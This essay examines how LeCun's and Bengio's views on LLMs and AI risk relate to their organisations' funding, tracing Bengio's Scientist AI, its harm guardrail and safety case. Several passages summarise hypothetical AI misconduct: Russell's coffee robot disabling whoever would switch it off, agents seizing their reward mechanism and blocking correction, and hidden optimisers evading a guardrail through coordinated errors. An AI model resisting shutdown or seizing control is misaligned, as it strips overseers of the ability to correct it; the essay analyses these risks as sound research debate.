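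Goyal and Bengio wanted to build such preferences, which they call inductive biases, into neural networks. The August 2022 revision of their paper, from three months before ChatGPT's release, describes more data and computing power as "important but insufficient" without them. This is a capability critique, but it is milder than LeCun's "never" of the same month, because Goyal and Bengio hoped to extend deep learning and admitted that they didn't know how to combine all the pieces in one system.

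In early 2023, Bengio and Hu's *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML* turned the critique into a research plan. It split reasoning into knowledge, which a world model holds, and inference, which uses that knowledge to answer questions. Go shows why the two need different networks, since its rules fit on a page but playing like a champion takes a very large network. The world model should be compact because real data are limited. The inference network can be enormous because it can practise on an endless supply of questions that the world model generates. An LLM does both jobs with one network, which Bengio and Hu call its Achilles' heel. They thought further scaling was "unlikely to resolve" LLMs' reliability issues.

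For the inference machine they proposed generative flow networks (GFlowNets), a method that Bengio's laboratory had developed. A GFlowNet builds an object step by step, for example a molecule one atom at a time, and learns to produce each finished object x with a probability proportional to its score R(x):

P(x) = R(x) ÷ (sum of the scores of all possible objects)

Suppose three explanations of some data score 6, 3 and 1. A system that maximises the score will always give the first, whereas a well-trained GFlowNet will give the three explanations 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. These proportions help show how uncertain one should be.

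Bengio and Hu mention safety only in passing. They write that a system that relies on a single model of the world may be confidently wrong and make "unsafe decisions". They don't discuss extinction or machines with goals of their own.

### What he said about catastrophe before 2023

In the 2016 interview, Knight asked whether AI might start to improve itself and become hard to control. Bengio answered that nobody built AI that way, and that machines learned slowly and in very specialised ways. He worried more about military uses, manipulative advertising and lost jobs, though he agreed that people should discuss the long-term consequences. Soon afterwards, a doctoral student in his laboratory wrote in the online discussion *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks* that "he has moved on this issue", apparently towards more concern. The student's account is second-hand, but Bengio's next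 statements are consistent with it.

In January 2017, Bengio attended a conference on beneficial AI at Asilomar. In *Yoshua Bengio Interview* (Conn, 2017), he agreed that he hadn't thought about AI safety as much before the meeting. The technical proposals of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who works on controlling AI, had impressed him. Bengio signed the conference's principles, including one under which designers should assure that highly autonomous systems share human values. He objected to the word "assured" because perfect alignment might be impossible. Despite this doubt, he still counted careless or malicious people among the greatest dangers.

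Bengio's fullest early statement comes from a public argument with LeCun in autumn 2019, preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell argued that a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable anyone who might switch it off, since it can't fetch coffee when it's off. LeCun replied that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build such a machine without safeguards. Bengio moderated, and thought the main question was whether researchers could give machines the right values, which he wasn't sure they could do.

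Bengio granted that future systems might get around people's attempts to set their objectives, "although probably not in the near future". He found this hard to rule out completely and wanted more research. He also liked Russell's suggestion that a machine should estimate how uncertain it is about an action's consequences and avoid the action if it might hurt people. Bengio's later guardrail works on almost the same principle.

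By 2019, Bengio had accepted in principle that AI could pose a catastrophic risk, but he thought it was a long way off. In 2023, he came to expect it sooner and became willing to change more of his own work because of it.

### The change of mind and the essay of May 2023

*Scientist AI*, a set of notes on Bengio's 2025 talks, dates his realisation to January 2023. The notes are a late and indirect source, so the order of his own publications is better evidence for when he changed his mind in public. His post with Hu, from early 2023, shows no alarm. The next post on his website is about slowing the development of systems that pass the Turing test, and the one after that proposes a new kind of AI. By 2 June he had told the BBC that he regretted not putting safety ahead of usefulness, according to Tech Newsday's *AI pioneer expresses regret for not prioritizing safety during AI advancement*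 (2023). He therefore changed his mind publicly in the first half of 2023, about two years before LawZero.

Bengio published the proposal in *AI Scientists* on 7 May 2023, according to *Annotated reply to Bengio's AI Scientists*, a response on the forum LessWrong. Bengio argues that a system with a goal, such as curing cancer, will form subgoals that its designers did not foresee and may not want, and that nobody knows how to rule out the harmful ones. In his view, though, much of what people want from AI is knowledge, which a system can supply without pursuing goals in the world. It could work like an ideal scientist who never runs an experiment, considering every theory that fits the data, weighing each by its probability, and answering questions by averaging over them. People would decide what to do with the answers. Governments could then ban powerful autonomous systems unless someone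 proved them safe.

Bengio has rewritten this essay on his website since May 2023. The current version adds the guardrail, in a section on quantitative safety guarantees, and a long warning about self-preservation. The May 2023 version had neither, and made the simpler claim that a system that doesn't act in the world doesn't need alignment. Anyone who cites the current text as the original would therefore date the guardrail too early.

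### Bounds on harm, August 2024

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues published a mathematical treatment of the guardrail, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, in August 2024. They added LawZero to Bengio's affiliations only when they revised the paper in June 2025, so the revised version could mislead a reader about when the work was done. They imagine a committee of wise people, each with a theory that fits the data. One of them is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee votes on whether an action is safe, the majority may overrule the member who is right. If it always follows its most pessimistic member, it will be safe but may forbid almost everything. Bengio and colleagues instead weight each warning by the plausibility of the theory behind it.

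Let τ be a theory, D the data, x the proposed action and its context, and H the event of harm. The plausibility P(τ | D) is proportional to the theory's prior probability multiplied by the probability it gave to the data. The system looks for the theory with the largest product

P(τ | D) × P(H | x, τ, D)

and treats that theory's estimate of harm as an upper limit on the real risk. Suppose, purely for illustration, that three theories have plausibilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and estimate the probability of harm at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The products are 0.06, 0.15 and 0.09. The system adopts the second theory and assumes a risk of 0.5, while a plain weighted average would give 0.3.

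The proof assumes that the true theory is also the most plausible. The system picks the theory with the largest product of plausibility and estimated harm. That theory is no more plausible than the true one, so its estimate of harm must be at least as large. Bengio and colleagues show that the true theory will eventually become the most plausible if the observations are independent draws from the same source and the prior gave that theory some chance. They also derive a bound for data that are not drawn this way.

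The limit's weakness is that it is only guaranteed to hold eventually. With too little data, it can fail when the danger is greatest and the evidence for it is still thin. If the third theory in the example is true, the system assumes a risk of 0.5 when the real risk is 0.9. Bengio and colleagues also leave open how developers would collect data about harm.

### The case against agency, February 2025

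The 2023 essay gave one main reason to avoid agents. In February 2025 Bengio and colleagues replaced it with a much longer case, which included replies to some obvious hopes. They argue that an AI that imitates people might not stay at a human level, because it learns from nearly everyone who has ever written anything, and millions of copies can exchange information far faster than people can. A bargain between people and machines might not last either, because bargains tend to last when neither side is sure of winning a fight, and a system that no longer needed human labour might be sure. They also argue that an agent trained to maximise its reward would do best, if it could, by taking control of the reward mechanism and then stopping anyone from taking it back.

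Their remedy depends on their claim that dangerous agency requires intelligence, affordances (the actions open to the system) and goal-directedness. They define a goal as a preference for one outcome over another when all else is equal. A chess program has a goal because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained only to match its data has none, but a designer could give it one by counting one category twice as heavily as another. If all three are necessary, developers can reduce the danger by removing goals and restricting actions while still making systems more intelligent.

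That "if" matters because, by the same definition, an LLM that has only been pretrained has no goal either, yet Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that simple software around it can make it pursue one. In the rewritten 2023 essay, Bengio reserves the name "AI Scientist" for the network that generates theories, and calls the network that answers questions an "AI Agent", because people could use its answers to act. In the 2025 paper, both networks belong to the non-agentic Scientist AI. It is defensible to claim that the system won't develop goals of its own, but the design doesn't prevent other people from giving it some.

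To keep goals out of the system, Bengio and colleagues distinguish what is true from what people have asserted. If the training data contain the sentence "AI will never surpass humans", the system should learn that somebody wrote it and estimate separately whether it is true. They also isolate the training objective from the real world, and suggest asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the AI has no influence, so that a forecast about an election can't help bring about its own result. GFlowNets reappear as one possible way to do the inference. In the short term, they planned to fine-tune an existing frontier model into a guardrail, a much less pure approach than their long-term plan of training from scratch.

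In April 2025, before LawZero launched, Bengio described non-agentic AI in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025) as the start of a possible path towards safe agents. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) later announced that its researchers were working on agentic extensions. Bengio's earlier statement counts against the possible criticism that LawZero's mission drifted under pressure to be useful.

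### The safety case of July 2026

Bengio was giving talks on a formal safety case by 2 October 2025, the date on his slides for *A Safety Case for the Scientist AI* (Bengio, 2025). LawZero released the finished argument, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, on 2 July 2026. In it, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) ask how likely training is to accidentally produce a dangerous system. Their answer concerns one component, the Predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement is true.

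Software first rewrites each source in the training data so that claims become records of who claimed what. Even a greeting becomes a factual statement, such as "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'". The Predictor then has to treat the truth of each claim as a hidden cause that might explain why someone made it. This should lead the Predictor to explain what people say instead of imitating it.

They also propose a training rule called consequence-invariance, under which developers must never reward, penalise or select a Predictor because of what happens in the world after someone uses its predictions. The rule forbids ordinary reinforcement learning on outcomes, and even choosing between two saved versions by checking which did better after release. The Predictor may still forecast the effects of its own answers, but training gives it no incentive to influence them.

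A guardrail then compares the odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the odds if it withholds the answer, and blocks the release when the difference is too large. A dangerous Predictor is one that would still cause a specified harm too often from behind this guardrail. To do that, Bengio and colleagues argue, it would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Few of the possible Predictors have such a pattern of errors, and training doesn't search for them. This gives the central result:

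P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

To define R, Bengio and colleagues sort all possible Predictors into bands by their score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training begins, and C is the largest factor by which training can raise that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. These figures are only illustrative, because Bengio and colleagues argue that C and R are small but do not measure them.

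The multiplication is easy to accept, so the result depends almost entirely on the arguments for R and C. The argument for R is fairly convincing for elaborate plots, because these need many errors that fit together. It gives little support for ruling out harms that a single mistake could cause, which Bengio and colleagues exclude. The argument for C is less convincing. Even if training has no reason to favour dangerous Predictors, it might do so by accident if a feature that improves predictions happens to occur with the dangerous pattern. Bengio and colleagues call this accidental enrichment, and the theorem assumes a limit on it.

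One objection is that a network might develop a hidden optimiser with its own aims. Bengio and his colleagues reply that such an optimiser would either show up in the written explanations that accompany the Predictor's answers or have to sustain coordinated errors, which they consider very rare. They concede that a network could hold beliefs it can't express in words. They have specified what the rewriting of sources must achieve but have not yet supplied a complete algorithm for it.

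The safety case leaves out deliberate misuse, agents that people build on top of the Predictor, groups of interacting Predictors, and the possibility that the data are too poor to reveal a hazard. LawZero repeated several of these limits in its announcement, although a senior director there also called Scientist AI "the ideal solution" for monitoring frontier systems. The September 2026 paper *AI Safety* describes it more modestly, as one part of a wider system that also needs independent verification and operational controls. In its April interview with Bengio, 80,000 Hours (2026) also reported a more practical worry among critics, that frontier models are advancing so fast that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter.

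### What he had published before LawZero

| Claim | In print by | Source |
|---|---|---|
| More data and computing power are not enough | August 2022 | Goyal and Bengio |
| The world model and the inference machine should be separate | Early 2023 | Bengio and Hu |
| AI with goals may form harmful subgoals, so build AI without them | 7 May 2023 | Bengio |
| Block an action if a cautious estimate of harm is too high | August 2024 | Bengio and colleagues |
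| Dangerous agency needs intelligence, affordances and goals | February 2025 | Bengio and colleagues |
| Separate truth from assertion, and isolate training from the world | February 2025 | Bengio and colleagues |
| *LawZero launches* | *3 June 2025* | |
| Training has only a small chance of producing a dangerous Predictor | July 2026 | Bengio and colleagues |

Only the last claim came after LawZero's launch. It adds a theorem and detailed training rules to the existing diagnosis and basic design, and reverses none of the earlier claims. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of shaping, in which LawZero's needs produced Bengio's view.

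The February 2025 paper is weaker evidence than its date suggests. It lists no LawZero affiliations, but LawZero had donors and an incubation phase at Mila before it launched, and at least six of Bengio's twelve co-authors later gave LawZero as an affiliation. The paper was probably a plan for an organisation that some of them expected to join. The May 2023 essay is much stronger evidence, though Bengio already had institutional ties by then, since he had thanked Open Philanthropy, later a LawZero donor, for funding in 2017.

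### An old programme with a new purpose?

Considerable evidence supports the suspicion that Bengio relabelled his existing research. The May 2023 essay uses the same Bayesian methods as the post with Hu, which Bengio links to as pointing "in the same direction". He also says that one path may both cure hallucination and poor reasoning in LLMs and make AI safe. The resemblance goes back to his 2017 work, in which one network proposed a thought and a verifier estimated whether it was true. In the 2026 safety case, a network called the Explainer proposes statements and the Predictor estimates whether they are true. Bengio and colleagues still describe the two as System 1 and System 2.

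But the resemblance does little to distinguish between the two readings, because a researcher who became sincerely frightened would also use the tools he knew best. The parts of the programme that Bengio gave up are more informative.

The main change concerns agency. In 2017 Bengio built his theory around a learning agent and expected the agent's reward to ultimately teach it what to pay attention to. Goyal and Bengio wanted deep learning to include "more notions about agency, reasoning and causality". The consequence-invariant training of 2026 excludes the kind of reward that the 2017 design relied on. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio acknowledges that his research had long taken human intelligence as its model, "including its capacity for agency", and asks whether that is still wise. If he had only wanted a new label, he could have kept the agent and advertised it as safer because it reasoned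 better. Giving up agents may now help LawZero stand out from companies that build them, but Bengio gave them up in May 2023, when he had no such organisation.

He also dropped much of the old argument for his programme, which was that scaling alone would leave machines unable to reason reliably. By February 2025 he and his co-authors were citing a decade of steady gains from scale. In the October 2025 slides, Bengio extrapolated a trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete and projected human-level planning within five years. Someone trying to rescue a research programme would be unlikely to volunteer that the competing approach was working so well.

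The relabelling charge therefore fails against Bengio's warning, which he took largely from people outside his laboratory, including Russell, and which conflicted with his own earlier designs. The charge is stronger against his remedy. He chose, out of all the possible responses to dangerous agents, the one his laboratory already knew how to work on, so his judgement that Scientist AI is the right answer deserves more suspicion than his judgement that there is a problem.

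## Funding and governance at Meta, AMI Labs and LawZero

Staff and budgets now depend on Scientist AI and JEPA. Even if both critiques came first, the organisations now give LeCun and Bengio reasons to defend them. The strength of those reasons depends on who funds each organisation, who makes its decisions, and what each man personally stands to gain. It also depends on which technical claims the organisation needs to be true, because an interest in one claim is easy to mistake for an interest in a similar one. AMI Labs, for example, needs world models to work, but it could do well even if LLMs also worked.

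### Meta

Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising. Its founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, controls most shareholder votes because he owns shares that carry ten votes each. LeCun therefore never had final authority over strategy. Meta paid him a salary and very probably shares, as it does with most senior employees. That gave him a stake in a company whose success depended far more on advertising than on his theory of intelligence.

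Meta published the weights (the learned numbers that determine how a network behaves) of its Llama models so that other people could run and modify the models. OpenAI and Google mostly charged for access to their models. Zuckerberg argued in July 2024 that giving Llama away didn't cost Meta much revenue because selling access to models was not its business. Meta also benefited because outside developers improved the software around Llama, and competitors found it harder to charge high prices when a similar model was free.

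This policy made sense only if releasing a powerful model was acceptably safe, because a developer can't recall weights once people have copied them. If a future Llama might help someone build a weapon, or act against people's wishes, open release would be a terrible idea. LeCun thought the risk of catastrophe was negligible, and he supported open research. Both views suited Meta, and they came from a Turing Award winner whom journalists wanted to quote. But Meta's position didn't depend on him. In September 2026, months after LeCun had left, Zuckerberg opposed calls to slow down AI development that OpenAI and Anthropic supported, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Deutschland und Kanada wollen Entwicklung von KI "im Dienste des Menschen" vorantreiben*.

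LeCun's capability critique suited Meta much less, especially once the company began to spend heavily on LLMs. In 2025, as part of a reorganisation of its AI work, Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data for such models. People who believed LeCun would have questioned this spending if they were shareholders, and would have had less reason to join Meta if they were good LLM researchers.

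LeCun's doubts about LLMs undermined the case for Meta's spending on them, but helped to justify releasing them openly, because publishing an LLM can't put a superhuman machine into the wrong hands if LLMs are a dead end. It's unclear how much he risked by expressing these doubts, since Meta was rich enough to fund research on alternatives in case he was right. His dissent is better evidence of independence in 2025, when Meta had staked far more on LLMs, than in 2022.

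### The AMI Labs seed round

AMI Labs announced its first big investment on 10 March 2026, when it was less than three months old. According to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026), it raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. Five investors led the round: Cathay Innovation, Greycroft, Hiro Capital, HV Capital and Bezos Expeditions, which invests Jeff Bezos's fortune. Nvidia and Samsung also invested, and SiliconANGLE mentions several backers whom the company did not name.

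AMI Labs was starting with about a dozen employees in Paris, New York, Singapore and Montreal, according to The Decoder's *Investors bet $1 billion on Yann LeCun's vision for AI beyond LLMs*, which called the $1 billion round Europe's largest seed round ever. The company raised more than $80 million per employee. Investors were paying for a thesis and the people who held it, above all LeCun, since they can't have based such a price on sales.

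AMI Labs was valued at $3.5 billion before the $1.03 billion investment and therefore at about $4.5 billion after it, so the new investors received roughly 23% of the company (1.03 ÷ 4.53) if they all bought ordinary shares. The founders, the staff and any earlier investors kept the rest. At that price, each 1% that LeCun owns is worth about $45 million, but he can receive that amount only if he is able to sell and finds a buyer at that price. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, lists no funding round after March in its profile *AMI Labs*.

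LeBrun manages AMI Labs, but as chairman LeCun has much more influence over strategy than he had at Meta. He is also less free to change his mind about LLMs. Meta would have been pleased if he had decided they were the right path after all, but at AMI Labs he would have to explain that decision to people who invested a billion dollars partly on his word, and to researchers who left other jobs to work on his idea. The difficulty of retracting may matter more to him than the money.

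### What the investors are betting on

Some investors in AMI Labs' billion-dollar round can also profit from LLMs, so the size of the round is not a good measure of their opposition to LLMs. Nvidia makes the chips on which most companies train LLMs, and AMI Labs will also need a lot of chips. Nvidia can therefore profit whichever approach succeeds, so its investment is very weak evidence that it agrees with LeCun. Cathay Capital has also invested in both approaches. It explains in *Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) is Enabling the Next AI Revolution* that it backed LeBrun "from the early days" of Nabla, whose products use language models.

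Sacra gives the longest list of investors in AMI Labs, including Toyota's venture fund, the advertising group Publicis, Singapore's state-owned Temasek, the French state investment bank Bpifrance, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation that Schmidt founded with his wife, supports LawZero. His money therefore supports both critics, although they disagree about the danger of AI and about how quickly scaling will produce powerful systems, so a critic's funders are a poor guide to the critic's beliefs. Schmidt may think that each man could be partly right, or he may just be hedging.

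AMI Labs told investors it would build systems that cope with the real world better than products like ChatGPT. LeCun went further at RAISE, a technology conference, in July 2026, where he presented LLMs as a dead end while explaining why he had left Meta (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

AMI Labs's business needs only a weak version of the capability critique, that LLMs handle cameras, machines and other physical systems badly enough that customers will pay for something else. The company could prosper by selling better software for robots and factories even if LLMs took over most office work. The strong version, that scaling will never lead to human-level intelligence, helps the company by making it a possible successor to OpenAI rather than a specialist supplier, and so makes a $3.5 billion price for a dozen people easier to defend. The funding therefore gives LeCun a reason to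 stress the strongest form of a view he already held, as amplification predicts.

AMI Labs could fail even if LeCun's critique of LLMs is right, because its own method might not work at scale or a competitor might build a better world model first. LeBrun predicted that companies would adopt "world models" as a buzzword to attract investors. This is somewhat flattering to AMI Labs, since it implies that the imitators will be less serious. But it also implies that investors will fund a fashionable label. If so, their enthusiasm is weak evidence that the technology works, and that applies to the money LeBrun himself raised.

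Cathay also says that AMI Labs emphasises safety and reliability, so a warning that LLM agents in particular are unsafe would be a good sales argument for the company. Bengio's warning is more general and also covers the systems that AMI Labs plans to build. LeCun hasn't made full use of the narrower argument, since he blamed the recent incidents with rogue agents on leaky sandboxes and not on LLMs. This is modest evidence that his view of AI risk doesn't simply follow the interests of AMI Labs.

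### LeCun's interest in other AI companies

In August 2026 LeCun joined 224 Ventures, a venture capital fund that invests in young AI companies. *Yann LeCun's second attempt at a VC fund lands with $100M* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the fund has more than $100 million in assets, mostly from people who work in AI, and invests $1 million to $5 million at a time. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads development of Gemini, Google's family of LLMs, also joined the fund.

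A fund like this does well when AI startups in general do well, and many of them build their products on LLMs. LeCun therefore probably has some financial interest in the success of LLMs, as he did through Nabla, even though he calls them a dead end. That interest is likely to be small compared with his stake in AMI Labs. It is also consistent with his stated view, because he has always acknowledged that LLMs are useful.

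### LawZero's donors

LawZero had raised about US$30 million when it launched in June 2025. Its donors included Schmidt Sciences, Jaan Tallinn (an engineer who helped create Skype), and two organisations that had funded work on catastrophic risks from AI for years, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute. The Gates Foundation later gave a grant for new benchmarks and algorithms. LawZero did not disclose the amount but said its total funding had passed US$35 million, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*. The World Economic Forum's biography *Yoshua Bengio* also lists Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs give away part of their wealth, as a donor.

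These donors don't expect a financial return from LawZero, but several of them believe the danger is real. If Bengio concluded next year that agents were easy to control, Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute would have little reason to keep funding LawZero. Like LeCun, Bengio has backers who chose him for views he already held and who might leave if he changed his mind.

The donors' interests are also mixed. Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic, which trains the kind of agents that Bengio warns about. A donor in his position could fund LawZero because he worries about his other investments or because he wants the whole industry to become safer and more profitable.

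### The Canadian and German grant

In February 2026, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that his government had signed a letter of intent to become a "meaningful backer" of LawZero. The lab wanted to grow to more than 200 staff, and Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* that it couldn't yet say how much money it was asking for. The same month, Canada and Germany signed a declaration that named LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation.

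On 16 September, Canada and Germany announced C$300 million for LawZero. Germany is to pay half, which Unternehmen-Heute puts at €100 million. Soltys (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, wrote that LawZero had "secured" the money, but LawZero (2026), in the headline of its press release, described a commitment of "up to" that sum.

The full grant, paid in two installments of €100 million, would come to roughly US$230 million at the exchange rate Cathay used in March. That is more than six times the total private donations LawZero had reported when it announced the Gates grant. On those figures, governments would supply almost nine-tenths of LawZero's funding. AMI Labs' seed round would still be about four and a half times as large as the €200 million grant.

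When it launched in June 2025, LawZero said it was set up as a nonprofit so that it would be "insulated from market and government pressures". Having no shareholders doesn't protect it from pressure from its funders. The donors it named at the time were private, but two governments could now pay for most of its work, which makes the claim harder to accept.

Solomon said that the investment would strengthen Canada's "sovereign AI capacity" and that companies and researchers would build the next generation of AI "on Canadian terms". Sovereign AI usually means that a country can develop and run important systems without relying on foreign companies. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) describes a similar aim for the February declaration, reducing "strategic technology dependencies". Germany's digital minister,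 Karsten Wildberger, stressed safety more and called the project an alternative to autonomous agents that people might be unable to control.

The spending plans reflect these national aims. Germany's share is for research and development at LawZero's new German site, and LawZero intends to open an office in Berlin. In Canada, LawZero will set up its own computing infrastructure with the Canadian data centre companies Hypertec and 5C.

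Governments' interest in sovereign capacity could eventually conflict with LawZero's principles. LawZero says in a job advertisement that people should cultivate AI as "a global public good". If its researchers found a cheap and reliable guardrail for agents, an organisation that wanted to protect everyone would publish it at once, so that American and Chinese companies could use it. A minister who had paid for sovereign capacity might want Canadian and German companies to have it first. The two aims are compatible as long as LawZero mainly produces papers, jobs and prestige, but they would be harder to reconcile if it produced a valuable system.

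The grant probably puts more pressure on Bengio to make optimistic promises than to make dire warnings. Neither government needs him to exaggerate the chance of extinction, but both need Scientist AI to be useful, since a guardrail that only checks other countries' models would not make Canada or Germany much more independent. The German ministry says the system should be capable as well as safe and trustworthy. Bengio therefore has a new reason to be optimistic about how soon and how well Scientist AI will work.

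LawZero published its safety case in July 2026, between the letter of intent and the announcement of the grant. Two facts make it less likely that LawZero wrote it to win federal support. Bengio had presented slides on the argument the previous October, before Solomon announced any such support, and the finished text openly lists large gaps in its reasoning.

The terms of the grant matter more than its size because they affect how freely Bengio can report that Scientist AI doesn't work. He can do so if the governments pay for research and accept whatever it finds, but it would be hard if they pay only when LawZero delivers a working system by a certain date. The words "up to" fit either arrangement. Unternehmen-Heute's report gives the split between the countries and the purpose of the German money, but no payment schedule or conditions. It would also help to know who will own the results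 and whether either government can delay their publication.

### Who oversees Bengio

In January 2026, seven months after its launch, LawZero (2026) announced the first appointments to its board of directors and to a global advisory council. Maria Eitel, who founded the Nike Foundation, chairs the board. Another director is Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge who leads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Bengio also sits on the board, which oversees him as co-president. LeCun has a stronger formal position at AMI Labs than Bengio has at LawZero, because he is its chairman.

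An outside chair is a useful check on spending and conduct, but less useful for judging whether Scientist AI is a good idea. Eitel and Cuéllar made their careers in philanthropy, law and public policy, so they would need independent experts to tell them if the research was failing. LawZero's staff may not be the best people to ask. According to the same job advertisement, the organisation bases its scientific direction on Bengio's research and methods, so a researcher who loses faith in those methods has to disagree with the founder.

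LawZero has no shares, so Bengio can't become rich by selling it. He can earn a salary, but the greater attraction for a scientist of his standing is probably the chance to test his ideas with 200 colleagues and a dedicated data centre. The board could show that it takes these incentives seriously by keeping him out of decisions about his own pay and about whether to continue with his methods.

Bengio also has influence outside LawZero that LeCun lacks. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, an assessment of the evidence written for governments, and co-chairs a United Nations scientific panel on AI. He therefore helps tell governments how serious the danger is while leading an organisation that governments fund to reduce it. Many other scientists work on these assessments, which limits any one person's influence on them. But if the assessments rate the danger as high, LawZero's case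 for public money becomes stronger, so readers of the assessments or of LawZero's case should know that Bengio is involved in both.

### Grants to Bengio's laboratory before 2023

Bengio had received money for safety research long before LawZero. In July 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended $2.4 million over four years for the institute that became Mila, including $1.6 million for Bengio and his co-investigators at the Université de Montréal (*Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms*, 2017). A critic could argue that people who feared AI had been paying Bengio for years before he publicly expressed the same fear.

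The dates don't fit very well with the idea that Open Philanthropy's money made Bengio alarmed about AI. The grant came more than five years before he changed his mind, and he was already receiving the money in 2019, when he still thought the danger was a long way off.

Bengio also seems to have been interested in safety before the grant. Open Philanthropy said it had talked to him beforehand and found "significant overlap" between his views on AI safety and its own. In *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*, a discussion on LessWrong, one commenter remembered Bengio as "pretty dismissive" three years earlier and thought a conference in early 2017 had changed his mind. Another gave much of the credit to David Krueger, a doctoral student who ran safety meetings at the institute. These recollections are second-hand, but they agree with what Bengio himself said after the Asilomar conference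 that January.

Open Philanthropy also had little power over Bengio. It noted that the institute was already well funded and gave him the $400,000 a year that he said he could use productively. His laboratory had larger sources of money. In late 2016 Google gave $3.37 million to Bengio and seven others connected with the institute, their biggest grant from a private company, and IBM, Samsung and Intel had also supported him. Bengio told VentureBeat (*Google forms Montreal AI research group*) that he would not formally join Google because he wanted to stay independent. If grants determined his opinions, the technology companies' support would probably have kept him from worrying about AI.

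Still, Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant came with some expectations. Bengio could choose his own safety projects, although some of the funder's advisers had doubts about his plans. But Open Philanthropy expected to talk to him every year, and it warned that it would probably not renew the grant if he spent half or more of the money on directions it didn't find promising. It also hoped that his students would meet other safety researchers and that talented people would enter the field through his laboratory. The dates don't rule out that the money influenced Bengio slowly, by paying for students and visitors who kept raising safety until he took it more seriously.

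Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup, professors at McGill University, shared the remaining $800,000 in safety funding for work on the same agenda. Pineau later led AI research at Meta and didn't become a prominent voice for Bengio's position. This suggests that the grant was not enough to produce the view, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one other person, whose new employer had interests of its own.

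Open Philanthropy continued to support the institute. It paid for a smaller project with the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, and its *Mila AI Safety Research* records $2 million over two years. It had known Bengio for about eight years when it became one of LawZero's first donors. It is fair to say that Bengio had been close to the safety movement since 2017, had taken its money, and had continued to disagree with its more urgent members. His defenders would be wrong to present him as a scientist who had no connection with the movement until the evidence converted him.

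Most of Open Philanthropy's funds came from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Money made from Facebook was therefore funding safety research in Bengio's laboratory while Facebook employed LeCun. This is a reason not to infer a funder's influence from where its money came from.

### The claims that each organisation needs

| Claim | Meta, while LeCun was there | AMI Labs | LawZero |
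|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling LLMs will not lead to human-level intelligence | Harmful: undermines its spending on LLMs | Valuable for raising money, but not essential | Not needed; would make its work less urgent |
| LLMs deal badly with the physical world | Little effect | Essential | Not needed |
| JEPA will work at scale | Welcome, but optional | Essential | Not needed |
| The risk of catastrophe from AI is negligible | Helpful: supports open release | Helpful | Very harmful: removes the main reason to fund it |
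| Publishing the weights of powerful models is safe | Essential to its Llama policy | Not needed | Not needed |
| People may lose control of agents trained by current methods | Harmful | Helpful if true only of LLMs, harmful if true of any machine that plans | Essential |
| AI can be very capable without goals of its own | Not needed | Not needed | Essential |
| AI companies will not make their agents safe by themselves | Harmful | Little effect | Essential |

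The last claim is often overlooked. LawZero could be right about the danger and still lose its purpose if Anthropic, OpenAI or Google learned to control agents with more ordinary methods. Bengio would presumably be delighted, for the sake of his children and grandchild, but his role at LawZero still gives him an interest in doubting other people's solutions as well as in believing his own.

The table shows the direction of each incentive, and the sums give some idea of its size, but neither shows whether it had any effect. Investors and donors look for people who already agree with them, so a close match between a researcher's beliefs and his funding is to be expected under shaping, selection and amplification alike, and does little to distinguish between them. A larger sum also doesn't imply a larger influence. Meta had far more money than AMI Labs and an obvious interest in LLMs, yet LeCun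 kept criticising them while Meta paid him. The C$300 million can't have caused an essay that Bengio published in 2023, but it could affect how he describes a disappointing experiment in 2027.

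## What each man said before and after changing organisations

LeCun's incentives reversed when he left Meta for AMI Labs, so comparing what he said about LLMs before and after the move can show whether his views follow them. If incentives shaped his views, he should have been mild about LLMs while Meta was betting on them and harsh once he had a rival company to promote. If selection or amplification was at work, his core claim should have stayed the same after the move, though amplification would have made him louder.

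Comparing a man with himself removes some of the usual confusion. LeCun had the same training, temperament and fondness for video in both jobs, so none of these can explain a change. But the evidence about LLMs changed between 2022 and 2026, and so did the number of journalists asking him about it. The standard correction is to subtract the change among peers who saw the same evidence and kept the same interests:

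effect of the stake ≈ (critic after − critic before) − (peers after − peers before)

LeCun chose when to leave, which also complicates the comparison. If his view hardened first and led him to leave, his statements would differ before and after even though the new stake had not caused the change. An interest can also begin before a job does, because someone planning a company has a reason to promote its thesis while still employed elsewhere.

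### Meta's turn to language models

Meta scrambled to respond to ChatGPT. Zuckerberg created a generative AI unit to turn research into products, and the company's leaders committed fully to Llama, according to Heikkilä's January 2026 Financial Times interview with LeCun, *Computer scientist Yann LeCun*.

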